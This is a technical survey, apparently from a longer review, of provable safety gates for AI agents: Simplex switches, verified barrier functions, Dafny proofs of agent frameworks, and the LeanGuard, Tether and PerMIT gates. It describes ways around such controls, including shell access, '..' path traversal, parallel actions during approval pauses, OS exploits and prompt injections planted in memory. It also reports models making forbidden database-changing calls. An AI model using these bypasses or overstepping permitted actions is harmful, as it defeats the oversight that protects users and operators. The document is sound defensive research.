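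A reachable-set calculation covers all the possible positions and speeds together. The exact set is often too complicated to compute, so the program computes a larger set with a simple shape, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain it. If the box lies inside *R*, so does every state the car can reach. A box that is much too large makes the backup take over unnecessarily, but never makes the switch accept an unsafe action.

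*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* computes reachable sets while the vehicle drives. The safety controller takes over if the vehicle's reachable set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. For a full guarantee, the safety controller must also be able to recover from every state in the vehicle's reachable set.

A small onboard computer may be too slow to compute a safe set at run time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* explains that sets prepared in advance take little computation to check but restrict the agent more. It also describes designs that verify a whole sequence of commands at run time and use a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time.

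Prebet and colleagues' highway shield has a proved fallback of this kind, and it prevented every crash in its simulated trials. The F-16's automatic recovery system has been used in real flights, but one rescued pilot is too little evidence to estimate how often it would fail. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) moved the approach from simulation to real drones, which used neural-network controllers and stood in for spacecraft.

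A system can have more than one backup controller. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a car with two backups to its main controller. The first is still meant to reach the manoeuvre's goal safely. If its conditions are about to fail, the second takes over and only avoids collisions. Each switch happens early by a small, fixed margin, so that the next controller starts in a state from which its proof holds.

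### Checking a learned barrier

Barrier functions for complicated systems are hard to find by hand, so researchers train neural networks to represent *h*. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) train such a network on randomly sampled states. The loss penalizes the network if *h* is positive at an unsafe state or negative at a safe one, or if no available control satisfies the condition on *h*′.

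A low loss does not prove that the condition holds between the samples. If the condition fails in one-millionth of the state space, a million random samples have about a 37 per cent chance of missing that region entirely, and an attacker who influences the agent may steer it there. The loss is also an average, so a few states that violate the condition barely affect it.

A proof must show, over the whole region, that *h* is negative at every unsafe state and that some available control satisfies *h*′ ≥ −α*h* wherever *h* is not negative. An SMT solver for real numbers, such as dReal, can search for a counterexample to these conditions, but the search becomes very slow for larger networks.

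Bound propagation is faster because it doesn't calculate the exact values. To prove that *x*² − *x* + 0.8 is positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, a program can bound each term separately. Since *x*² is at least 0 and −*x* is at least −1, the total is at least −0.2. This bound is too low to prove the claim, so the program splits the interval in two. Between 0 and 0.5, the total is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. Between 0.5 and 1, it is at least 0.25 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.05. Both bounds are positive, which proves the claim.

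*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this for neural networks. The verifier encloses each curved function between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the region into smaller pieces, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once.

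For barriers in continuous time, the program must also bound the slope of the network, because *h*′ depends on both the slope of *h* and the motion of the system. Vertovec and colleagues extended bound propagation to these slopes. On two test systems, their method verified networks with two hidden layers of 64 units in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. Their largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds to verify, while dReal ran out of time.

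The number of regions to examine also matters. Another network, with just two layers of 64 units, took 36 minutes because the program had to examine about three million regions. The six test systems had between two and four state variables, and only two included a control. The other four test the mathematics of the barrier but contain no agent to restrain.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and proof. The loss uses bounds on the network's outputs over entire sets of states instead of its outputs at sample points. It reaches zero only if those bounds prove that the network meets every condition for a barrier certificate, so training can stop at zero loss.

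Training succeeded from all ten random starting points on each of 13 test systems, which had two to nine state variables. On one system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in only eight of ten runs. But the networks were small, with at most ten units in a layer, and their design had to suit the system. The simplest design never succeeded on a system with exponential terms, even after 10,000 rounds of training. The barrier certificates also apply to systems without a free control, so they don't by themselves provide a filter for an untrusted agent.

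The number of state variables also limits these proofs. Nine are enough for a simple vehicle, but a busy street with ten other road users has at least forty if each has a position and a velocity in two dimensions.

### Learned filters for language-model agents

A language model that acts through text has no equations of motion to put into these proofs. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of a Simplex system but trains both the switch and the backup through trial and error in a simulator. The resulting filter, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads the same text as the agent. It estimates how close the system would come to failure if the agent took its proposed action and ReGuard then did its best to recover. If ReGuard predicts a failure, it acts instead of the agent.

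In a simulated driving task, ReGuard on its own reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which had no training for the task, failed in 59.4 per cent. ReGuard is clearly better, but it still fails too often to give a guarantee. In 44 per cent of the cases in which its recovery would fail, ReGuard predicted that it would succeed. Its version of *R* therefore doesn't meet the obligation that the backup can recover from every state in the set.

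Pandya and colleagues also paired a monitor that looked only one step ahead with a separately trained recovery policy. The recovery policy performed well when it was in control from start to finish, but paired with the monitor it barely improved the success rate, because the monitor's warnings came too late. A Simplex switch would have the same problem if its *R* were wrong for its backup controller.

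Some safety filters can be written as exact rules instead of learned, even for an agent that works through text. In ReGuard's shopping task, the agent starts with too many items in the cart and may remove five of them before checkout, with a budget of $50. If *k* removals are left, the cart is recoverable exactly when the items other than the *k* most expensive cost at most $50 in total. In one run, an agent without a filter had three removals left and items costing $14.47, $16.99, $34.00, $101.99 and $209.99. It removed the cheapest and could no longer meet the budget, because the next two cheapest cost $50.99 together. The exact rule would have blocked that removal and permitted any of the other four. ReGuard kept seven of eight test carts within the budget, while the exact rule would succeed with every cart that is recoverable at the start.

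## Proving the software between a language model and its tools

A language model produces only text. An agent framework reads the text, works out which tool to call and calls it. The framework is ordinary code, so the induction that worked for payments and brakes can work for it too. Moon and Varshney call this containment verification. They verified PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines.

### A procedure without a body

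In Dafny, a method with a return type but no body stands in for the unconstrained agent. A toy framework with two kinds of action might look like this:

```dafny
datatype Action = Read(path: string) | Call(tool: string, arg: string)
datatype Event  = FileRead(path: string) | ToolCall(tool: string, arg: string)
                | NoEffect

predicate Permitted(e: Event, files: set<string>, tools: set<string>) {
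  match e
  case FileRead(p)    => p in files
  case ToolCall(t, x) => t in tools
  case NoEffect       => true
}

method {:extern} AskModel(log: seq<Event>) returns (a: Action)  // no body

method {:extern} Perform(e: Event, files: set<string>, tools: set<string>)
  requires Permitted(e, files, tools)

method Run(files: set<string>, tools: set<string>, max: nat) {
  var log: seq<Event> := [];
  var steps := 0;
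  while steps < max
    invariant steps <= max
    invariant forall e :: e in log ==> Permitted(e, files, tools)
  {
    var a := AskModel(log);
    var e := match a
      case Read(p)    => if p in files then FileRead(p) else NoEffect
      case Call(t, x) => if t in tools then ToolCall(t, x) else NoEffect;
    Perform(e, files, tools);
    log, steps := log + [e], steps + 1;
  }
}
```

`Perform` stands for the code that opens the file or runs the tool. Because of its `requires` line, Dafny accepts a call to `Perform` only if it can prove that the event is permitted.

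`AskModel` could return any of infinitely many paths and tool names, but only four cases matter, because a path is either in `files` or not, and a tool name is either in `tools` or not. Each case takes one line of logic. If the programmer forgot the test `p in files`, Dafny would report an error at the call to `Perform`, even if no real model had ever returned a path outside `files`.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) does the same in Lean for a small formal language used to program agents. Its theorems hold for every function that takes the call number and the messages so far and returns a reply. In a live run, that function is a request to a real model over the internet.

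### Actions, events and the policy

Moon and Varshney describe a framework as a labelled transition system, which consists of states, starting states and steps between states. Each step is labelled with the action *a* that the agent returned and the event *e* that the framework produced in response. A boundary event records an operation that crosses from the framework into the outside world, such as reading a file.

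A rejected action still produces a step, with the event "no effect". Without that step, the proof would not cover a buggy framework that carried out the action anyway.

The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) on each whole step, as it was for payments. Suppose the agent may read `report.txt` and call a tool named `search`, and nothing else:

| The agent asks to | The framework's event | Does the step satisfy the policy? |
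|---|---|---|
| read `report.txt` | reads `report.txt` | yes |
| read `passwords.txt` | no effect | yes |
| read `passwords.txt` | reads `passwords.txt` | no |
| read `report.txt` | calls `search` | only if Π ignores *a* |

The last row is a framework bug that runs an allowed tool nobody requested. The proof catches this bug only if the engineer wrote a policy that compares the event with the request. As Moon and Varshney describe it, the PocketFlow policy restricts which events may occur but does not compare them with the request.

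### Refinement

In the toy framework, anyone can see the policy in the code. A real framework also tracks which part of the workflow is running, what has happened so far and whether the run has ended, and these details obscure what the code permits. The usual remedy is to write two transition systems. One is a specification that contains only what matters for safety and is short enough for a person to review. The other is a program model that contains the remaining details. A refinement proof then shows that every step of the program model matches a step the specification allows.

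Engineers were using refinement in Dafny long before anyone applied it to agents. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues used it to prove implementations of distributed systems correct. *Igloo* (2020) points out that their abstract model and implementation are both in Dafny, so nobody has to link the results of two different tools.

Write *s* for a state of the program and *t* for a state of the specification. The engineer defines when *s* matches *t*, usually by discarding the details that the specification leaves out, and likewise when a program event *e* matches a specification event *f*. The specification has a policy Π_M and the program has a policy Π_I. The engineer has to prove three conditions:

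- Initial match: every starting state of the program matches some starting state of the specification.
- Step simulation: if *s* matches *t*, and the program can go from *s* to *s′* with action *a* and event *e*, then the specification can go from *t* to some *t′* with the same action *a* and some event *f*, where *s′* matches *t′* and *e* matches *f*.
- Preservation of safety: if two steps match in this way and the specification's step satisfies Π_M, then the program's step satisfies Π_I.

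The engineer also proves by induction that the specification is safe, meaning that all its steps satisfy Π_M whatever actions the agent returns. By the soundness theorem, every step of every run of the program then satisfies Π_I, for any agent.

To prove it, take any run of the program, with states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, actions *a*₀, *a*₁, … and events *e*₀, *e*₁, …. The initial match gives a starting state *t*₀ of the specification that matches *s*₀. Whenever *tₙ* matches *sₙ*, step simulation gives an event *fₙ* and a next state *tₙ*₊₁ that matches *sₙ*₊₁. Repeating this step gives a complete run of the specification with the same actions *a*₀, *a*₁, ….

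The specification is safe for every sequence of actions, so Π_M(*tₙ*, *aₙ*, *fₙ*, *tₙ*₊₁) holds at every step of this one. By the third condition, Π_I(*sₙ*, *aₙ*, *eₙ*, *sₙ*₊₁) holds too, which is what we wanted to prove.

In this argument, the agent only supplies the actions. Step simulation must keep the action the same because Π may compare the request with the effect. If the specification could substitute a different request, it might have a matching step even when the framework did something the agent never asked for.

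Most of the work goes into step simulation. Suppose the specification counts every request towards a limit of 100 steps, but the program counts only the requests it grants. After one rejected request, the specification's counter is at 1 and the program's is still at 0, so the states no longer match and the proof fails. This is a real bug, because an agent that kept requesting forbidden files could keep the program running for ever.

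### From the model to real files and payments

The theorem covers events in a mathematical model. It also covers real effects only if the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop (complete mediation) and the events accurately describe what the tools do. If a tool that is supposed to read a calendar also accepts every invitation it finds there, the model records only a read, and the proof does not cover the acceptances.

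Moon and Varshney conclude that a deployed agent can break its policy in three ways: the refinement may be false, a real effect may bypass the modelled events, or the policy may leave out something that people care about. Dafny rejects the proof in the first case but can't detect the other two.

Other projects state similar conditions. The framework in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) is independent of the model only "insofar as consequential actions pass through" its trusted interface. *Agenra* (2026) checks each call with a compiled Lean program that comes with proofs, but unverified Python code translates the policy and connects the checker to the tools.

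The facts that reach a checker can be wrong too. *NOMOS* points out that VeriGuard, one of the 2025 systems, verifies its policy code in advance but has a language model fill in the code's arguments at run time. For example, a verified rule might permit refunds up to the price of the order. If the language model misreads a price of 50 as 500, the rule works as verified but still approves a refund of 400.

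Concurrency is a more serious gap, because Moon and Varshney's model leaves it out and many real frameworks run several branches of a task at once. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when one branch pauses for human approval. Five of the six frameworks can pause before an action, and in all five, an action in a parallel branch took effect during the pause, so clicking "reject" afterwards came too late to stop it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 live runs designed to provoke it. It should be rarer in ordinary use, because in realistic customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time.

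Khan's remedy is a separate gate, outside the framework, that every action has to pass. He verified a model of the gate's core, then compared the model with the running code on 12 million operations and found no difference. He calls this evidence of refinement, not a proof. A full proof would need methods that handle concurrency, and *Trillium* (2021) notes that IronFleet's method does not support concurrency within a single machine.

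### The PocketFlow proof

A PocketFlow workflow is a graph. Each node does one piece of work and returns an action, and the framework follows the edge labelled with that action to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that every file the agent has read is in its workspace, that every tool it has called is on a list of allowed tools, and that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed limit.

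The refinement proof also needed an inductive invariant about the program's bookkeeping, for instance that the length of the recorded history matches the step count.

Moon and Varshney tried the method in four runs across two workflows, an agent that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, which brings its own risks, and Dafny checked them. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Dafny took only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path from one node to the next and accepted every final proof.

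Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python. In the Python version, the method without a body calls a small piece of connecting code that fetches the agent's next action. According to the Dafny manual, programmers have to write such connections by hand, so the proof doesn't cover them. It doesn't cover the compiler either. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on sequences of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

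*AxDafny* (2026) offers a little more evidence about the compiler. Its system generates verified Dafny solutions to programming problems and runs the compiled Python on the problems' original tests. Some verified solutions ran out of time or memory, but none of the observed failures was a wrong answer.

The protection the workspace rule gives depends on its exact wording. In the published theorem, a file is in the workspace if its path starts with the workspace's path. If both paths are plain strings and the workspace is `/work`, then `/work/../etc/passwd` passes. But an operating system reads `..` as "go up one directory" and opens `/etc/passwd`, outside the workspace. The theorem would still be true, so the framework has to convert each path to its final form before checking it.

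### Why a shell weakens the guarantee

Suppose an engineer adds a tool named `shell`, which runs any command it receives, to the allowed tools in the toy framework. The proof still succeeds unchanged. The agent can now call `shell` with `cat passwords.txt`, which prints the contents of a forbidden file. The log records a call to an allowed tool and no forbidden file read, so every invariant holds.

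Moon and Varshney accept this limit, writing that a generic shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning the agent can do whatever the shell can do. The value of the proof therefore depends on how narrow the framework's designer makes the interface. If the only way to pay is an action that takes the name of an approved supplier and an amount up to 100, the agent cannot request a larger payment.

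*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers at the software company Zup blocked their agent's tool for deleting files, then found that the agent could still delete files through the shell. They added blocklists for specific commands and an option to have a person approve every shell command.

If an agent keeps its shell, no program can in general predict exactly what each command will do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains why in discussing a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. A script might run another program and then do something unsafe. The unsafe part happens only if the other program finishes, so a checker that could always determine whether a script was dangerous could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

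A gate on typed actions doesn't have to predict what an agent will do. When the agent requests a particular file, the gate looks the file up in a list. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that a superintelligence can't be contained, but their argument applies only to a checker that has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. A shell checker can also avoid this problem by refusing every command it can't fully analyze, although it will then refuse many harmless ones.

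In practice, developers settle for reducing the risk. *CARE* (2026) converts each command to a standard form, checks it for known signs of danger and uses a language model to judge borderline cases. In tests it stopped attacks while letting most harmless work through, but there is no proof that the commands it allows are safe.

A proof about a terminal program covers only the effects included in the program's formal model. *MAGS* (2026) uses language models to translate agents' output into Dafny and prove it safe. An independent security check rejected 18 of 100 terminal programs that had passed verification. Most of the failures involved privileged access or concurrency, which the generated Dafny models represented only in part. For robot control and graphics-processor code, all the verified samples passed the independent check, because their models already included the properties it measured.

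A narrow interface can let a model batch its tool calls instead of making slow requests one at a time. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares five interfaces for office agents, one of which lets the model write a short program that can call only the tools in a fixed catalogue. The program may contain loops and run calls in parallel, without access to a shell. The soundness theorem covers these calls if they reach the gate one after another, but parallel calls would need a proof that handles concurrency.

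Wider interfaces also take more work to verify, because the proof has a case for each kind of action. PocketFlow has only four kinds, and Moon and Varshney regard frameworks with dozens of actions as the real engineering test of their method.

### Permitted actions can still be wrong

A typed action can contain free text. If the agent may send email, a policy can restrict the recipients, the attachments and the number of messages, but the body is a string, and a type check can't show whether it is true. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee. *NOMOS* likewise covers what an agent does through its tools but not what it may say.

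A gate can apply simple rules to text. The system in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification*, for example, compares one free-text field with a fixed list of telltale words. Such a rule is exact, and an engineer can prove that the gate enforces it, but an agent can convey the same information using words that aren't on the list.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that typed calls make policies easier to enforce, but that their arguments can be valid and still mean the wrong thing. If a user asks for a flight to Birmingham in England and the agent books one to Birmingham in Alabama, the destination is a real airport and the price may be within the budget. A gate could catch the mistake only if it had a reliable record of what the user wanted.

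### Do better models weaken the guarantee?

Moon and Varshney claim that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. A seminar announcement for their work explicitly applies this claim to superintelligent and adversarial systems. The claim is correct for the theorem, because the proof already covers the most damaging sequence of actions and a more intelligent agent can do no more than find that sequence.

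For a deployed system, the claim is too strong, because the theorem's conditions may be false and a more capable agent is better at finding where they fail. Verified software has had such faults before. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the abstract of a study that found 16 bugs by reviewing and testing IronFleet and two other verified systems. All were caused by violations of assumptions that the verified parts relied on. Some crashed servers, and some invalidated the verified guarantees.

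A secure operating system is another such assumption. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw disclosed in April 2026 under the title "732 bytes to root on every major Linux distribution". An agent that can exploit a flaw like this from inside one of its permitted tools can bypass the gate. The flaw is present whichever model the agent uses, but a weak model may never find it.

Moon and Varshney's better argument is that when a framework differs from its specification, engineers can find and correct the difference in the code, and the correction works equally well against the next model. Training a model to behave well offers no comparable assurance, because developers have to check the behaviour again in every new model. They also recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, which restricts the whole process from outside and can stop some of the effects that bypass the gate.

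## Verified rules for approvals, spending and data flow

The PocketFlow proof covers a policy that mostly lists the files the agent may read and the tools it may call. Many ordinary rules can't be written as a list. A shop may allow a refund only after the customer has confirmed it, and an office may allow an upload only if the file contains nothing confidential. To enforce such rules, the gate has to keep a record of what has happened, and the proof has to cover every way that record can change.

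### Rules that depend on the past

LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built for the shop, keeps a history of events and takes a snapshot of the shop's database before each decision. After admitting a call, it adds a reservation to the history before the tool runs, and later adds the outcome (success, failure or unknown). An operation that the agent may perform only once is therefore used up as soon as the gate admits it, and the reservation stays if the outcome is unknown.

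A customer's confirmation covers one exact action, including its arguments and the details the customer saw on screen, and can be used only once. If a customer approves a refund of 20, the agent can't use that approval for a refund of 30 or for a second refund of 20.

Rules can refer to the history through three operators:

- *Previous* is true if a property held at the last relevant event.
- *Once* is true if a matching event happened at any earlier point. For example, the agent may change an order only if it has read that order's status.
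- *Since* is true if a condition has held continuously from some earlier event until now. For example, an identity check might count only if the conversation has concerned the same customer ever since.

A rule can limit each operator to a period of time or to events that concern one order or customer. Without the limit to one order, a rule that requires the agent to read an order before changing it would let the agent change order 18 after reading only order 17.

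The rules come in three kinds. A permit makes an action possible, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. The gate admits a call exactly when

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurred).

The last condition matters because the third is negative, so missing data could wrongly satisfy it. Suppose a forbid rule blocks payments from frozen accounts, and the database fails to return an account's status. A poorly written program might treat "the account is frozen" as false and let the payment through. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error and refuses the call.

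### What the LeanGuard proof covers

Sankar and colleagues wrote a second, independent definition of what the rules mean, using LeanLTL, a Lean library for linear temporal logic. That logic refers to future events and the rules refer to past ones, so the team reversed the history, putting the newest event first. "Previous" then becomes "next", "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until".

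They then proved that for every rule and history, the program that evaluates the rule returns true exactly when the reversed history satisfies the temporal-logic formula. They extended the proof to the whole decision, including error handling. Lean checks these proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so the gate doesn't need a new proof for each call.

The theorem rules out bugs such as an evaluator that mishandles "since" and accepts a lapsed confirmation. It can't show that the rules match what the shop wants. A drafting tool produced candidate rules from the written policies of the shop, the airline and the telecom company. People then reviewed and corrected these candidates, which resulted in 45 rules for 43 tools.

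### What the gate stopped and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Five language models each attempted 278 tasks. Without the gate, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of the 1,390 conversations. The true number may be higher, because nobody can tell afterwards whether a simulated customer would have confirmed an action. With the gate, no forbidden call ran, as expected from a design that runs only the calls the gate admits. The experiment is therefore more informative about the gate's drawbacks.

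Without the gate, the models completed 72.7 per cent of the tasks. When the gate refused calls without giving a reason, they completed 68.9 per cent, a statistically significant drop. When it named the broken rule and added a hint, they completed 70.9 per cent, which is not significantly different from the result without a gate. The hints also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because the models were less likely to repeat a call that the gate had just refused.

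Nearly all the drop in success was in retail, where the rate fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent with hints. It rose by about 2.5 points in the other two domains. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and blocked 158 calls, which may explain part of the drop.

A second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against attacks. The gate reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, and that of indirect ones, which reach the agent through the data it reads, from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. But success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because the agents had permission only to read and no way to obtain approval for a change. Such a restriction stops an agent from being tricked into trading shares, but also from making trades its owner wants. In finance, success on harmless tasks fell from 86.7 per cent to zero. In the medical tasks, the gate refused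 to register patients, so almost everything that followed failed too.

The telecom tasks are a fairer test, because the harmless ones rarely require a change. The success rate on harmless tasks stayed at about 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. It is still unknown how well the gate would do in finance or travel with a policy that permits legitimate changes.

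In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the harm was in the agent's reply, for instance a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. The gate had admitted no tool calls that changed anything, and no rule about tool calls can prevent harm in a reply.

### Gates that improve results

A gate can also help an agent finish its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one to cancel a ticket when the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, now an old model, 78 per cent of the failures they observed left the database in the wrong state without any error message to alert the agent or the airline.

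They added four small gates, written in ordinary Python with no proof. The success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a larger set of new runs showed almost the same gain. The improvement was concentrated in tasks where a gate blocked something. A smaller test with GPT-5.2 showed a gain of 10.4 points, but they ran it only once and treat the result as suggestive.

One gate, which checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, produced nearly all of the benefit. It was right all 161 times it refused a call. Another gate was right only 5 per cent of the time. A proof like LeanGuard's would not have detected the difference, because it shows that the evaluator applies the rules correctly, not that the rules are good.

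Reddy and colleagues also found that gates add little in retail, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests. That fits the LeanGuard results, in which the retail rules had a drawback and did not increase the number of completed tasks. A developer can therefore estimate the benefit of a gate in advance by checking which forbidden requests the tools would carry out. Unlike LeanGuard, the Python gates let a call through if they crash. This avoids false refusals, but an attacker who can crash the gate can bypass it.

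### Repairing a refused call

Sometimes a call is wrong in only one argument, such as the card to refund. The gate could then find the right card instead of leaving the agent to guess. Sankar and colleagues wrote a Lean program that tries up to 32 small changes to a refused call, using only changes that a developer has said preserve the user's intent. It returns the first change it can prove would make the policy admit the call.

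They ran the program on 1,613 refusals recorded in the τ²-bench tests. Most could not be fixed by changing argument values, because the agent had used the wrong tool, skipped an earlier step or lacked approval. Argument values caused 252 of the refusals, and the program repaired 88 of them with a proof, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases it redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method.

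The agents never received these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. Each proof also holds only for the records as they were at the time, so the gate would have to recheck the repaired call before running it.

### Following data through files

LeanGuard refuses general shell commands because it can't determine what they will do. Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, designed Tether for coding agents that need a shell. Tether first runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back any network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

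The state has three parts: a label σ(*f*) for each file or network address *f*, a label *T* for everything the agent has seen so far, and the agent's privilege level. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, the confidentiality labels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, from least to most restricted. A second label records whether data is trusted. If *x* ⊔ *y* is the more restrictive of two confidentiality labels, the main update rules are:

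| Action | New state |
|---|---|
| The agent reads *f* | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) |
| The agent writes its own text to *f* | σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *T* |
| A command copies *f* to *g* | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ the label of *g*'s folder |
| A command deletes *f* | σ(*f*) becomes the lowest label |
| A command uploads *f* | unchanged |

An upload doesn't change any label, so the protection comes from the policy, which checks *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) before the upload happens.

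In the earlier example of the report and the confidential inventory, the inventory is Sensitive, the report starts as Public, and the outside website may receive only Public data. The agent gives three commands:

| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
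| Upload the report | Sensitive | refuse | Sensitive |

If the agent first copied the inventory through ten temporary files, each copy would keep its label, and the same rule would block the upload. If the agent later replaced the report with a copy of a public template, the report's label would return to Public and the gate would allow the upload.

Copying the inventory doesn't change *T*, because the text goes from one file to another without reaching the model. Displaying it would raise *T* to Sensitive, and no rule lowers *T*. From then on the agent couldn't upload even an unrelated public file to that website. The gate has to be this strict because it can't predict what the model will do with information the model has seen.

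Similarly, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the data moved from the first to the second. This prevents it from missing a flow between the files but causes some unnecessary refusals.

### What Tether proves

One group of Lean proofs establishes four properties of the policy language. Adding a permissive rule can't override another rule's refusal, no rule can bypass a policy the developer marked as required, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a refused action leaves the security state unchanged.

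The second group concerns the 24-rule policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their tests. They proved seven invariants for sequences of permitted actions of any length:

- Secret data never reaches an agent that had none at the start.
- An agent that has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data can't raise its privileges.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
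- After seeing Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it can't use most of those exceptions either.
- Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only those hosts and the application's own services.
- No data goes to a blocked host.
- If the task has a list of approved hosts, the agent can contact only those hosts, local ones and the application's services.

In the first proof, which is typical of the others, *T* starts at Sensitive or below. The policy permits a read only if the file's label is also at Sensitive or below, so the more restrictive of the two labels is still at most Sensitive. The theorem covers the data as well as the label, so the invariant must also state that every file holding secret data is labeled Secret. The copying rule preserves this property. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

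These proofs take the abstract actions as given. Nobody has proved that Tether translates the operating system's calls into the right actions, and a missed copy would leave a sensitive file labelled Public. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations and comparing the result with the known answer. They also had a language model try to defeat the system on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of the system as they fixed the gaps it found.

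### What "in scope" leaves out

On the two sets of coding tasks mentioned earlier, Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks and raised false alarms in 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of the harmless runs. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for and 7 from contact with undeclared websites. Tether was arguably right to refuse those. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the computer, which opens secret files whether or not the agent needs them.

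For comparison, Sistla and colleagues tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command. Given Tether's policy, it caught 89.2 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms in 3.5 per cent of harmless runs, slightly below Tether's overall rate of 4.7 per cent. It could also give different verdicts on the same run across repeated attempts.

A run was in scope only if Sistla and colleagues could replay it and Tether could trace every action in it. This excluded runs that used databases or left processes running in the background. Tether can refuse such actions, but then it also refuses legitimate ones.

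The condition also excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as putting harmful code into a file the agent is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other can be judged only by examining their content. The perfect score therefore applies only to a selected part of the problem. The researchers also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it may cause more false alarms on new tasks.

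Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contains an attack and the false-alarm rate is 4.7 per cent, the gate will stop about 48 runs in every thousand, of which 47 are harmless. People who review the stopped runs may soon get used to approving them.

### Keeping planted text out of memory

Labels on files mainly stop confidential data from getting out. But an agent with a long-term memory can also take in an instruction planted in a web page, store it for weeks and act on it in a later conversation. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restricting how the agent can use its memory.

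The state contains the stored text, a mark on each item showing whether it is trusted, and a log of confirmations. Text the user types is trusted. Everything from tools and websites is untrusted until somebody confirms the exact text. When the agent recalls an untrusted item, it receives only a reference, not the text. A second language model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted text and also returns only references. Before the agent reads one of these items or passes it to a sensitive tool, a gate displays the exact text and asks for confirmation.

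Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design and checked them in Lean for a single user. The first, which concerns actions, is that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either text the user typed or text that someone confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The confirmation doesn't cover the purpose of the call or the role of the argument, so if a user confirms an account number as the source of one payment, the agent may later use the same number as the destination of another.

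The second theorem compares two runs with the same user input, the same random choices and the same timing, but different untrusted text in memory. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same answers in both runs, then the agent does the same things in both. In symbols, for runs ρ₁ and ρ₂,

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂),

where DT is everything the gate displayed and decided, and Beh is the sequence of the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Planted text can therefore influence the agent only through something that appeared at the gate.

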